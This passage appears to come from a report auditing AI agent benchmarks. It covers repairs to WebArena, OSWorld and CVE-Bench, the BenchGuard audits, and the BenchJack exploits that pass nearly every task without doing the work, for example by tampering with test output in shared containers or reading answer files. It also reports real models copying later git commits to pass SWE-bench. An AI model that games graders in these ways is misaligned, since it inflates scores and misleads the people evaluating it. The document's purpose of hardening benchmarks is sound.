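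The software company ServiceNow later reviewed every task, reference answer and grader. Its *WebArena-Verified* keeps the original websites but no longer grades answers with a judging model or by searching for the expected text in a longer reply. Agents must return their answers in a fixed structure, with a code that indicates whether the task succeeded. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains that the instruction given to the agent includes this format. The grader compares values by type, so it can treat two ways of writing the same date or price as equal. For tasks that change a website, the grader checks the site's stored data.

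The review found that graders had rejected correct answers, the opposite of the error Zhu and colleagues had measured. *WebArena Verified*, the paper on the new release, reports that the repairs reduced these false rejections by about 11% for the one agent it tested. Both findings can be right, because Zhu and colleagues looked for undeserved passes, while ServiceNow checked each task and could notice false rejections. The original scores may have been too high for some agents and too low for others.

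### OSWorld

OSWorld gives an agent a virtual Linux computer and tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or finding something on the web. Many of the graders for web tasks look for an element on a page by its label or position in the page's code. When a site's owner redesigns the page, the grader can no longer find the element and fails an agent that completed the task correctly. Kang's blog post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* shows a grader still looking for the label `search-date` after the site had dropped it.

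Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. They report that this lowered the section score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on the benchmark, by 28 percentage points. But the 13 broken tasks make up 28% of the section, so the agent could have lost that much only if it had done all 13 correctly, which is possible but would be surprising. It is safer to treat 28 points as the most that any agent could have lost in the section. Across the 361 tasks that evaluators normally use, the loss is at most 3.6 points.

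XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that created OSWorld, released a major revision called OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. It changed most of the instructions and graders. Some of the old graders had rejected valid work. For example, one task was to join two data files, but the instructions didn't specify what to do with the header rows. The revised grader accepts every sensible way of joining them. Another task was to change a code editor's background. The developers had marked this as impossible, but models did it by installing an extension.

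Epoch AI then reviewed a version from after this revision. One reviewer inspected and categorised every task, a second gave another opinion on a random sample, and they based most of their percentages on how often they agreed. They concluded that serious errors still made about 10% of the tasks invalid. This figure is a share of tasks, unlike the checklist's headline result.

Some graders could reject correct work, and others could accept bad work. In one task, the user asks for cars available for hire from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the grader also requires a pick-up and return time of noon, which the user never mentioned. In another, the user finds a spreadsheet's cells too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The grader checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that shrinks the page to an unreadable 10% passes.

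Many more tasks were ambiguous without being clearly invalid. One asks the agent to align a text box to the right, which could mean moving the box or moving the words inside it. One reviewer considered the task too ambiguous to be valid, while the other thought a sensible guess would succeed. The reviewers noticed that people who knew the conventions for slides or code were less likely to object to a task. OpenAI's annotators had disagreed in a similar way about GitHub issues.

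About 10% of OSWorld's tasks still relied on live data from the internet, so the revision had not removed the cause of the failures that Zhu and colleagues found. One grader looks for hotel listings at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's website. Epoch AI also found that agents can do about 15% of the tasks with typed commands alone, and can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and scripts in another 30%. A higher score may therefore reflect better programming rather than better use of a graphical desktop.

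The maintainers changed another 10% of the instructions after the July release, and correcting impossible tasks can make newer models look better than older ones. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists a top score of 90.2% as of August 2026. The top entry therefore fails about as many tasks as Epoch AI found to be invalid, although they may not be the same tasks.

XLANG Lab has since produced OSWorld 2.0, a separate, harder benchmark with 108 long tasks. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page lists 31 self-hosted websites, which protect the tasks that use them from outside redesigns. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average instead of a single pass-or-fail check. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, a task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, so one faulty checkpoint could still invalidate the result for a whole task.

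### The repair of CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair a benchmark that some of them had built. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known security weaknesses in web applications, and it accepts any of eight types of attack. Two of its graders had serious faults.

One grader checked for time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into the queries a website sends to its database. The attacker may not be able to see the answers, but can make the database pause if a guess is right. Each delayed response confirms a guess, so the attacker can extract data piece by piece. The command for a pause is `SLEEP`, and the old grader gave a pass if that word appeared in the database's log.

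A command can appear in the log without running. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang give the example of a query for users who have a certain name *and* meet a condition containing `SLEEP`. If no user has that name, the combined condition is already false, so the database skips the second half. The attack has failed, but the old grader counted it as a success. The new grader requires the agent to extract data from a specific column, which it can't do just by writing the command. Success rates fell by up to 32.5 percentage points.

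The other grader, for attacks that trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server, checked whether anything had contacted that server. The researchers became suspicious when a fairly weak agent, based on GPT-4o, kept succeeding at a complex task that required it to build a malicious website. The agent had been contacting the server itself, which it could do because both were on the same internal network. After the researchers limited the server to traffic from the web application, success rates fell by up to 10 percentage points.

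The corrections changed the grading of nine tasks and three tasks respectively. If only those nine changed, the 32.5-point fall must be in a rate calculated over 27 tasks or fewer, so it may not apply to the whole benchmark. Both figures are the largest falls observed, not averages. The paper's abstract rounds the larger one to 33% and presents it as the reduction in overestimation from using the checklist.

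The repair shows how the checklist is useful during development, when the people applying it know the code and can fix what they find. Other developers have also used it this way. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve published machine-learning methods, applies the checklist's three parts to its own design. It describes how it keeps agents from accessing the held-out test data and acknowledges that it has no results from human researchers for comparison. This is a self-assessment, but readers can check each claim.

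### How far the checklist scores can be trusted

The measured flaws are the most reliable part of the audit, because the researchers published code that others can run. The scores in the first table are much less reliable. Every checklist item has the same weight, so failing to state a software version lowers a score as much as letting the agent overwrite the tests. SWE-Lancer scored 80% on task validity even though an agent could get full marks without doing any work, while GAIA scored 60% even though the researchers demonstrated no such exploit for it.

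The number of applicable items also differs between benchmarks. MLE-bench's perfect score for outcome validity is based on one item, and Cybench's and GAIA's are based on two each, while WebArena had to satisfy ten. A benchmark with several types of grader has more chances to miss an item, and missing one is enough to place it among the seven flawed benchmarks.

In many cases, Zhu and colleagues awarded a point because a benchmark's own paper described a suitable procedure. τ-bench received full marks for verifying its answers and checking that every task was solvable because its developers reported doing both, but Princeton HAL now lists faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. SWE-bench Verified received the same two points because its solutions came from real, merged pull requests, though OpenAI later judged 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks to be seriously flawed. A review of procedures can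 miss faults that only appear when someone reads the tasks individually, and is especially likely to miss tasks that reject correct work.

Some of the scores contradict the paper's own findings. The paper's main example of a task-validity failure is the do-nothing agent in τ-bench, but τ-bench scored 100% on task validity, including the item on exploitable vulnerabilities. Counting this failure would raise the number of benchmarks with task-validity flaws from seven to eight. The text criticises WebArena for not checking its judging model, but the detailed assessment awards the point because WebArena's developers had measured the judge's accuracy. SWE-bench Verified received a point for verified tests, although the explanation was that its paper "does not mention any verification process".

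A second, independent rater might have caught such contradictions. Zhu and colleagues assigned the scores themselves and reported no measure of agreement between raters. They also gave no error bars, because they said their experiments always produce the same result and rely on a single, fixed set of manual annotations. That is reasonable for the do-nothing agent, whose score never changes, but two careful people could disagree about whether a benchmark satisfies a checklist item. The project invites corrections to its assessments.

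The researchers chose ten popular, open-source benchmarks from a period of about 15 months rather than a random sample, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for agent benchmarks in general. Less popular benchmarks may have received less scrutiny and have more faults, while the developers of newer ones may have learned from these mistakes.

The paper's advice on correcting scores for known flaws also has a problem. It uses BIRD as an example, where a check of 500 tasks found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. Suppose that the grader therefore rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones at the same rate, $e$ = 11.65%. The formula for reported scores at the start of the report then becomes

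$$s = e + (1 - 2e)p.$$

Estimating the true success rate requires solving this formula for $p$. Zhu and colleagues instead substitute the reported score for $p$ and treat the result as the true rate. For BIRD's leading agent, which has a reported score of 74.9%, they get about 69%, while solving for $p$ gives about 82%. Their method would be correct if passes and failures were equally likely to be mistaken, but wrong reference queries are more likely to make a good answer fail than to make a bad one pass. A perfect agent would have a reported score of 88.35% under the formula, and their correction would lower it further, to 79%.

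## BenchGuard's 2026 audit of scientific benchmarks by language models

Many of the faults found in earlier audits were mismatches between two parts of a task, such as a test that requires a function name the issue never mentions. BenchGuard is a tool that looks for such mismatches by having language models read all the parts of a task together. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two benchmarks of scientific data analysis, where checking a task takes specialist knowledge as well as programming skill.

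### How BenchGuard works

BenchGuard gives a model the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and a description of the environment in a single prompt. The model first identifies what the task requires. It then checks whether the reference solution does that, the grader measures it, the instruction gives enough information and the environment has what the task needs. Finally, it merges findings that one repair would fix and separates any that combine several faults. BenchGuard also runs a few fixed checks that don't use a language model.

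For each finding, the model gives a category, a severity, its confidence, the supporting lines of code and a suggested repair. Experts then decide whether the finding is right. In BenchGuard's basic mode, the model only reads, whereas the agents in OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro could run the tests.

Tu and colleagues sort faults into four categories, with 14 subcategories:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
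|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The reference solution uses the wrong method, data or output format | It calculates the wrong deforestation rate |
| Evaluation | The grader checks the wrong thing, or rejects valid answers | It looks for drug names when the task asks for chemical notation |
| Instruction | The instruction is incomplete, contradictory or impossible to follow | It names the wrong data file |
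| Environment | The workspace does not support the task | A required software package is missing |

### Twelve defects in ScienceAgentBench

ScienceAgentBench has 102 tasks from fields such as computational biology, geoscience and psychology. For each task, an agent writes a program, and a script compares the program's output with the reference solution's. The benchmark's creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed the tasks in several rounds. With BenchGuard, Tu and colleagues still found 12 defects that the creators then confirmed. Each was in a different task, so at least 11.8% of the tasks were faulty.

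In one task, the instruction was to analyse `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution read `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. Judging by their names, the first file contains a heart recording with 1,000 measurements per second, and the second contains a different kind of recording with 100 per second. An agent that followed the instruction would get different results and fail. Checking that the reference solution passes would not have revealed the fault, because the expected results came from running that solution on the second file.

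Another task asked for a ranked list of drugs with "one SMILES per line". SMILES is a way of writing a molecule's structure as a string of characters, such as `C(=O)(O)P(=O)(O)O` for the antiviral drug foscarnet. But the grader searched each line for names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent could pass only by ignoring the instruction. Changing either the instruction or the grader could fix this. The benchmark's team changed the instruction to ask for names, although BenchGuard had classed the fault as an evaluation error.

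Seven of the 12 defects were in the instruction category, four in ground truth and one in evaluation. These counts depend partly on the prompt, which requires the model to assign a fault to the instruction when it could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution.

*D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the repaired benchmark. The repairs usually changed an agent's score by only one or two tasks. Claude Code, for example, went from 44.1% to 45.1%. The tested agents solved fewer than half of all the tasks, so they would probably have failed many of the 12 even without the faults.

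BenchGuard's results on this benchmark are weak evidence of how many defects it misses. Tu and colleagues used five models, which together identified all 12 defects when they were also given programs written by agents. But the list of 12 came from BenchGuard's own audit, so it would not include any defect that the tool could not detect.

### Why expert reviewers miss such faults

Tu and colleagues offer two explanations from psychology. One is fixation, in which people who have seen or built one solution have trouble thinking of others. The other is the curse of knowledge, in which people who know something forget that others don't know it. For example, an author who always adjusts for a patient's sex may not notice that the instruction never asks for it. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that experts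 are the least likely to spell out their assumptions.

Neither group tested this explanation, and it applies better to a task's author than to an outside reviewer. Reviewers may have missed the wrong file name simply because the instruction and the reference solution each look fine alone. A reviewer would have to compare the two line by line to notice the difference, which is tedious for a person but easy for a model.

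### Matching expert revisions in BIXBench

BIXBench has 205 tasks in bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. It is a better test of what BenchGuard misses, because experts had already revised some of its tasks without using the tool. They did this for Phylo, a biology software company with which several BenchGuard authors are affiliated.

According to Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026), the company sampled BIXBench's questions, removed some bad ones and revised others. Of the 50 tasks that remained, 17 had a revised question, a revised answer or both. The 50 exclude the questions that Phylo removed, so this 34% is not the share of BIXBench that is flawed.

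Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues and ran BenchGuard with five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A language model then judged whether each finding described the same problem as one of the issues, or at least pointed to the right area.

| Who had to find the issue | Same problem | Same problem or right area |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model on exact matches | 13 of 24 (54.2%) | 19 of 24 (79.2%) |
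| At least three of the five models | 11 of 24 (45.8%) | 21 of 24 (87.5%) |
| At least two of the five models | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 23 of 24 (95.8%) |
| Any of the five models | 20 of 24 (83.3%) | 23 of 24 (95.8%) |

The audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. Most of the 24 issues were missing details. For example, one question asked which genes were more or less active in patients than in healthy people. The reference solution adjusted for sex, which can change the list of genes, but the question did not mention the adjustment.

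The 83.3% depends somewhat on which model judged the matches. Two other models counted 19 and 17 exact matches instead of 20. Tu and colleagues checked the original 20 by hand and found no mistakes. A larger concern is that they refined their fault categories while auditing these same two benchmarks, so the tool may do less well on unfamiliar ones. They also tried a version of the tool on ProgramBench, which has a very different structure, and it flagged 114 likely faults in 45 of 200 tasks. The maintainers confirmed some, but Tu and colleagues do not say how many.

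### Findings that matched no known issue

The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 BIXBench tasks, and 272 of them (71%) matched none of the experts' issues, even partially. The experts' list may be incomplete, so the 71% is not a false-alarm rate. The published percentages imply that 220 of the 272 findings concerned the 33 tasks that the experts had left unchanged, where even a correct finding had no expert issue to match.

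One of the unchanged tasks is to find all genes whose activity differs significantly between two groups. The reference solution first drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, but the instruction doesn't mention this step. All five models reported the problem, adding five findings to the unmatched total. Tu and colleagues suggest that the experts overlooked it because the solution's author had a scientific reason for dropping the samples. But Phylo lists unexplained removal of samples among the faults its reviewers found, so they knew to look for it. They also deliberately kept some questions with missing details that a competent expert should be able to supply.

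Tu and colleagues sorted all 272 unmatched findings, which took less than an hour:

| What the finding was about | Findings |
|---|---|
| General complaints about grading, with no demonstrated effect on scores | 112 |
| Scientific choices that the benchmark's authors could defend | 48 |
| Information that the environment already provided | 44 |
| Valid clarifications that would not affect scores | 44 |
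| Contradictions that could change the answer | 24 |

The last 24 findings describe problems in five tasks, because several models reported the same ones. In one task, the grader removes the minus sign from answers. In another, the question is about a jackdaw but the expected answer seems to be for a zebra finch. Tu and colleagues call these possible defects, since nobody at BIXBench had confirmed them. The defects may not make the tasks impossible. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* reports that GPT-5.5, with web access, answered 49 of the 50 questions correctly, so it must have answered at least four of these five correctly.

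These 24 findings and the 111 that matched an expert's issue make 135 useful findings out of 383, or about 35%. The true share could be higher, because some of the 48 disputes over scientific choices may also be real faults, as the missing adjustment for sex was.

### Other audits with language models

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran a similar tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, many of which do not involve agents. The tool flagged a major fault in 25.7% of all tasks and in 20.6% of those in the agent and tool-use group. Reviewers checked 56 of the major findings from 12 prominent benchmarks and judged 73% correct, or 91% including partly correct ones. The share of tasks with real faults could therefore be noticeably lower than 25.7%, or higher if the tool missed many faulty tasks.

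Repairs to the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 give some idea of how many faults Auto Benchmark Audit misses. The maintainers had proposed repairs for 21 issues without seeing the audit, and Auto Benchmark Audit found 14 of them (67%) when it could also read records of agents' attempts. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used models to help repair the same benchmark, and repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. Measured against those repairs, the models caught 71.4% of the faulty tasks (20 of 28), and 57.1% of their flags were right (20 of 35). Since the models had helped to choose the repairs, an independent test might give worse results.

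Models had particular trouble detecting tasks that broke after release because an outside package or website had changed. The files of such a task may look consistent even though the task no longer works. Buchanan and colleagues relied on rerunning the reference solution to detect these faults.

A model may also lack information about what the benchmark's designers intended. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) had models search records of agents' work for flaws in benchmarks. The models reported missing Python packages in CORE-Bench as an error, but installing them is part of the task.

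*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) tests models at repairing benchmarks as well as auditing them. ELT-Bench has 100 tasks in which agents build data pipelines, and it grades each column of the resulting tables separately. Claude Opus 4.5 investigated 81 tasks that an agent had failed, and a data engineer reviewed every report. They found at least one benchmark fault in 67 of the 81 tasks (82.7%), and these faults accounted for 33.0% of the 660 mismatched columns. The agent had also made its own mistakes in 55 of the 67 tasks, so repairing the benchmark alone would not have turned most of these failures into passes. The corrections raised the agent's score from 22.66% to 32.51% of the tables it had to produce.

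Claude was much less reliable at correcting wrong answers than at finding them. It proposed new values for 30 columns whose expected answers seemed wrong. Three engineers independently worked out the answers themselves. They agreed with Claude only 36.7% of the time on average, and with each other 57.8% of the time. Zanoli and colleagues removed the 30 columns instead of choosing new answers.

*AgentSuite* (Suh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents another tool, COBA, which uses fixed rules and a language model to compare the parts of a task. They report that its results closely match those of expert reviewers and that flawed tasks can change the relative performance of models.

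Like OpenAI's 2024 annotators, BenchGuard looks mainly for faults that make a good solution fail. None of its 14 subcategories is specifically for graders that accept wrong or empty work, although a model could flag an overly generous numerical limit. Moussa and colleagues describe such a limit in a human-written grader for a task on predicting how readily polymers crystallise. The grader accepts a mean squared error of up to 350, but a program that predicts close to the average for every polymer could pass with an error of about 300.

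## BenchJack's 2026 search for exploits in ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a tool from the University of California, Berkeley, to find out whether an agent can get a high score on a benchmark without doing any of the tasks. It searches for faults that make this possible, which BenchGuard was not designed to find.

Most of the same team had published a smaller study of eight benchmarks in April 2026. Their exploits scored about 100% on six of the eight, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026). BenchJack automated the search and later reached 100% on OSWorld.

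### How the search works

BenchJack guides a coding agent (Claude Code in the published experiments) through three stages:

1. *Map the harness.* The coding agent reads the benchmark's code, finds the parts that run and score tasks, and lists every task. It also notes each point where the grader uses something that the agent being tested could control, such as a reply, a file or a program's output.
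2. *Scan for known flaws.* It checks for eight types of flaw and records where each one is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects. Ordinary code-checking programs help by pointing out suspicious lines.
3. *Build an exploit.* It writes and runs a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. A second pass checks that the exploit follows the rules and lists the tasks on which it worked.

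The rules limit the exploit to what an agent could do in an ordinary run. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and cannot change the benchmark's files beforehand. It also cannot use memorised answers or rely on mistakes in the user's setup. If the benchmark comes with working agent software, the exploit must use it, but a simple program that returns prepared responses replaces the language model.

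These rules are meant to exclude cheating by the people who submit an agent, such as hiding answers in its software. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, pointing out that a better grader cannot stop a developer who controls the whole harness.

Two of the ten exploits seem to go beyond what the rules allow. In WebArena, the program that replaced the agent's model also answered in place of the judging model, which an ordinary agent could not do. This may not have changed the result much, because the exploit had already obtained the expected answers and could have submitted them. The MLE-bench exploit downloaded public data that contains the answers, although BenchJack's instructions forbid downloading files to cheat.

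### Eight types of flaw

Wang and colleagues based their eight types of flaw on earlier incidents of reward hacking. The last column of the table shows in how many of the ten benchmarks each type was a main cause of the exploit. Some benchmarks count towards two types.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation | The agent shares an environment with the grader and can change things the grader depends on | 4 |
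| Answers within reach | The agent can obtain the reference answers | 2 |
| Running the agent's text | The grader executes text from the agent as program code | 2 |
| Unprotected judging model | The judging model may mistake part of the agent's answer for instructions | 0 |
| Loose text matching | The grader accepts replies that merely contain the expected words | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scoring code skips a check or treats an error as a success | 1 |
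| Trust in untrusted output | The grader believes results or files that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Needless permissions | The agent has powers the task doesn't require, such as administrator rights | 0 |

Needless permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own, but they can make other flaws worse. The types of flaw also overlap, so the counts in the table are only a rough guide. For example, Wang and colleagues list SWE-bench Verified's flaw under trust in untrusted output in their overview, but elsewhere use it as their example of poor isolation.

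The researchers also turned the eight types into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. It is narrower than the 2025 checklist because it covers ways to game the score but not whether instructions are clear or results have error bars. For example, it requires that grading code run outside the agent's container and that crashed tasks stay in the total when the score is calculated.

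Like the 2025 checklist, it also calls for testing with an agent that does nothing, and it treats any task on which that agent scores above zero as flawed. Under the last group, developers should attack their own benchmark before release and consider what would happen if the agent controlled each thing the grader reads.

### Near-perfect scores without any work

BenchJack produced a working exploit for all ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine. The table gives the number of tasks each exploit passed and the mistaken assumption it relied on.

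| Benchmark | Tasks passed | What the benchmark wrongly trusted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | Test results from a container where the agent's code also runs |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 of 731 | A results file that the agent's code can influence |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | A score file in a folder where the agent can write |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | Software in the agent's container that the tests later use |
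| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | Testing tools that the agent can replace |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | Information from the desktop that the agent controls |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | The agent's browser being unable to open the answer files |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | Hidden answers being impossible to recover from public data |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | The agent's code, which runs inside the grader |
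| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | The agent's answer, which the grader can run as code |

FrontierSWE consists of very long programming tasks, NetArena covers computer network management, and AgentBench combines several kinds of task. The AgentBench exploit passed every task in the database section and none elsewhere. On SkillsBench, a technical problem with containers caused the nine misses, so the misses do not show that those tasks had better graders. The paper lists 89 tasks for Terminal-Bench in its overview, the size of version 2.0, but 241 in its detailed results.

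On SWE-bench Verified, for example, an exploit can work on every task. The harness restores the official test files before running the tests, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. But it leaves other files from the agent's patch in place, and some of these can affect how the testing software reports results. The grader relies on that report and has no independent check on whether the tests passed.

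OSWorld's grader runs on a separate machine, but often has to rely on information from the agent's desktop to determine whether the work is done. BenchJack also confirmed that an agent could pass 30 deliberately impossible tasks just by declaring them infeasible.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws across the ten benchmarks. This count is less reliable than the exploit results because the coding agent found the flaws mostly by reading code, and Wang and colleagues do not estimate how many are false alarms.

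### Faults in a task and faults in the harness

Most of the 219 flaws affect either one task or every task in a benchmark. A task-level flaw might be an answer file left in one task's folder. A harness-level flaw is in the software that runs or scores all the tasks, so the same exploit can work on each of them.

The total number of flaws is a poor measure of how exploitable a benchmark is. BenchJack found a harness-level flaw in SWE-bench Verified that lets a single patch pass all 500 tasks. If all 219 flaws were in that benchmark and each made a different task exploitable, an agent would need 219 separate tricks to pass 44% of the tasks without solving them.

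Harness-level flaws are also hard to find by reviewing tasks. Even if OpenAI's 2024 annotators had rejected every unfair test in SWE-bench, the remaining tasks would still have run in an exploitable harness.

A weak test accepts some wrong solutions, so it can raise the score of an agent that is honestly trying to solve the task. A harness-level flaw may not affect scores for years, until an agent exploits it. If the exploit works on every task, that agent scores 100% regardless of its true success rate.

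### Repairing the benchmarks

Wang and colleagues then gave a second coding agent the exploit and the list of flaws for each benchmark, and the agent changed the benchmark's code to block them. BenchJack searched the repaired version again and tried to build a new exploit.

The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but the second search often found another way in:

| Benchmark | Hack rate before repairs | Hack rate after one round and a new search |
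|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |

(The hack rate is the share of tasks that an exploit passes without solving them.)

Repairs were most likely to hold if the agent could not influence the source of the grader's evidence. In Terminal-Bench, for example, the repaired harness put a secret code around the test output so that an agent could not pass off other text as the result. But the agent still had administrator access to the container where the tests ran, so it could tamper with the software that produced the output, and the harness would then put the secret code around a false result. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a benchmark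 needs a separate container for grading.

SWE-Bench Pro did better because the repairs moved part of the grading outside the container, made the agent's workspace read-only during grading, and cut off internet access. The new exploit worked only on Python projects. By the paper's count, 465 tasks come from projects in other languages, so the 171 tasks that remained exploitable were 23% of all tasks but about 64% of the Python tasks.

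Isolation doesn't explain every result. The repairs to MLE-bench removed the hidden answers from the agent's container, but anyone could still recover them from the competitions' public data. For FrontierSWE, Wang and colleagues could not obtain the original container images and used minimal substitutes. Some repairs never ran because files were missing, which made the second exploit easier, but they report that the exploit also worked on tasks where the repairs did run.

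The researchers continued with the four benchmarks whose hack rates had fallen by more than half: WebArena, OSWorld, AgentBench and SWE-Bench Pro. After up to three rounds of repair and renewed search, the hack rates were below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The OSWorld exploit that remained after the first round relied on the impossible tasks. The repaired grader required an agent to take some other actions before declaring a task infeasible, but did not check whether those actions were relevant to the task.

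### Repairs that reject honest work

A low hack rate alone does not show that a repair is good, because a grader that rejects everything also has a hack rate of zero. One OSWorld repair automatically scores tasks as 0 if their expected answer comes from the agent's own desktop. This stops agents from tampering with the answer, but agents that do not cheat also fail those tasks.

One repair to MLE-bench required a score strictly above the gold-medal threshold to earn a gold medal. Wang and colleagues list this as a success because it stopped the exploit from earning a gold medal in one competition. But the threshold in that competition was already the perfect score of 1.0, so the repair made a gold medal impossible for everyone.

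Zhong and colleagues' own repair method checks for this problem. One model attacks the grader, another repairs it, and a third tries to solve the task honestly. The method keeps a repair only if the honest attempt passes.

For KernelBench, the researchers saved time by checking each repair with the reference solution instead of the third model. The repaired grader blocked all the test attacks, but it also rejected every honest attempt, because the repairs had blocked a standard way of writing fast code that the reference solution didn't use. The researchers then had a model loosen the grader. The loosened grader still blocked all the attacks, and it accepted 98% of honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% of those by Claude Opus 4.7.

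Even with the third model, the repairs lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks from 76% to 65%, while the success rate of its attacks fell from 39% to 17%. Wang and colleagues do not report a comparable test of honest agents on their repaired benchmarks, so some of the fall in hack rates may have come from graders that had become too strict.

### From possible exploits to real scores

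Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show models using these exploits in normal runs, and that models might find some of them hard to construct. BenchJack can read the whole harness and retry after each failure, while an agent working on a task normally sees only the instruction and its workspace. The agent also has no reason to look for an exploit if it can do the work.

Zhong and colleagues tested a situation between these two, telling three leading models to look for shortcuts but not showing them the graders. At least one model found an exploit in 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks (16%), including 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (15%). A language model decided which passing attempts were exploits, and the researchers found no mistakes in the first 49 exploitable tasks they checked by hand.

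The difference between 15% and BenchJack's 100% on Terminal-Bench suggests that knowing how the harness works makes tasks much easier to exploit, though the two studies used different methods and possibly different versions of the benchmark. The 15% figure comes from models that were asked to exploit tasks, so it doesn't estimate how often models do so in ordinary use. Researchers have also found models exploiting tasks without being asked, in records of real runs. Reading a hidden grader's code may become less of an advantage as models get better at guessing how the grader works.

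BenchJack's results apply to the public harnesses. An AI company that runs the same tasks with its own software may grade them in a clean container or block internet access, and an exploit for the public version might then fail. The company's software could also have other faults that outsiders cannot check. Readers cannot tell whether a published score was open to these exploits unless they know how the company ran the benchmark.

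Zhong and colleagues' experiment on KernelBench also gives direct evidence that an automated search can stop too early. In one version, the attacking model could not read the grader, and repairs to one task were not shared with others. The model found no more exploits after two rounds of repairs, but Claude Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61% of its attempts against the repaired grader, the same rate as before the repairs. BenchJack reads the grader's code, so it should miss fewer exploits than a model that cannot. Still, its zeros for WebArena and OSWorld mean only that one search method, with one coding agent, found no further exploit.

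### Changes to Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since changed their rules and the benchmark's design. Their *leaderboard integrity update*, published in April 2026, requires submitters to provide a record of every passing attempt. An AI agent checks these records for reward hacking, and an attempt that exploited a loophole scores zero. The announcement mainly addresses agents that find solutions online and submitters who cheat.

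In version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team changed the harness to run the agent and the grader in separate containers and copy only the agent's finished files to the grader's container, as Wang and colleagues had recommended. During task review, the team also runs agents that try to cheat. Its announcements don't mention BenchJack or the April study, so the Berkeley work may not have prompted the changes.

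Separate containers do not stop an agent from finding a published solution. Agents in Terminal-Bench 3.0 have internet access, and the Terminal-Bench team relies on an instruction not to look for answers to specific tasks, which the team describes as surprisingly effective. In version 4.0, the team removed two tasks because their solutions were public. It also introduced a numbering system that distinguishes changes to a grader from changes to a task. Because the harness saves the agent's files, the team can close a loophole in a grader and rescore old attempts without running the agents again.

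## What run transcripts show about agents using the flaws

BenchJack's exploits show what an agent could do to a benchmark. Evaluators learn what agents actually do by reading transcripts, which record an agent's commands, their results and sometimes the model's written reasoning. These reviews have found shortcuts in anywhere from well under 1% of runs to most of them. Some reviews count every attempt at a shortcut, while others count only runs in which a shortcut led to a pass. Failed attempts are evidence about the model's behavior, but they don't inflate its score.

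### Fixes copied from repository history

Coding tasks often come with the project's git history, which may contain the fix the agent has to write. This affected the published score of IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of open coding models from IQuestLab. The lab first reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the lab had used outdated container images that let the model read later commits (saved changes to the code). The lab then reran the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%.

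The difference is 26 of the 500 tasks, but this is only a rough guide to how often the model copied a fix. It could have solved some of those tasks without copying, and scores vary from run to run.

A SWE-bench task is set at a moment before anyone had fixed the issue. Programmers often read a project's history, for example to find out when a bug appeared, but a programmer working at that moment could have read only the earlier commits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, makes this point in a review of its own tests. An agent that can read later commits in a test can't do so in real work, so its score doesn't predict how well it will perform there.

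In one of CAISI's runs, Claude Opus 4 searched the history for text related to the issue's tests and found a later commit that changed them. Because a single search can return both earlier and later commits, the command alone doesn't show whether the model was looking for the answer or just for context. In another run, o3 wrote that it would download the later change from GitHub for "a lesson", which is much better evidence that it had identified the code as a later change. If the later code helped an agent pass, the result is invalid regardless of the agent's intent.

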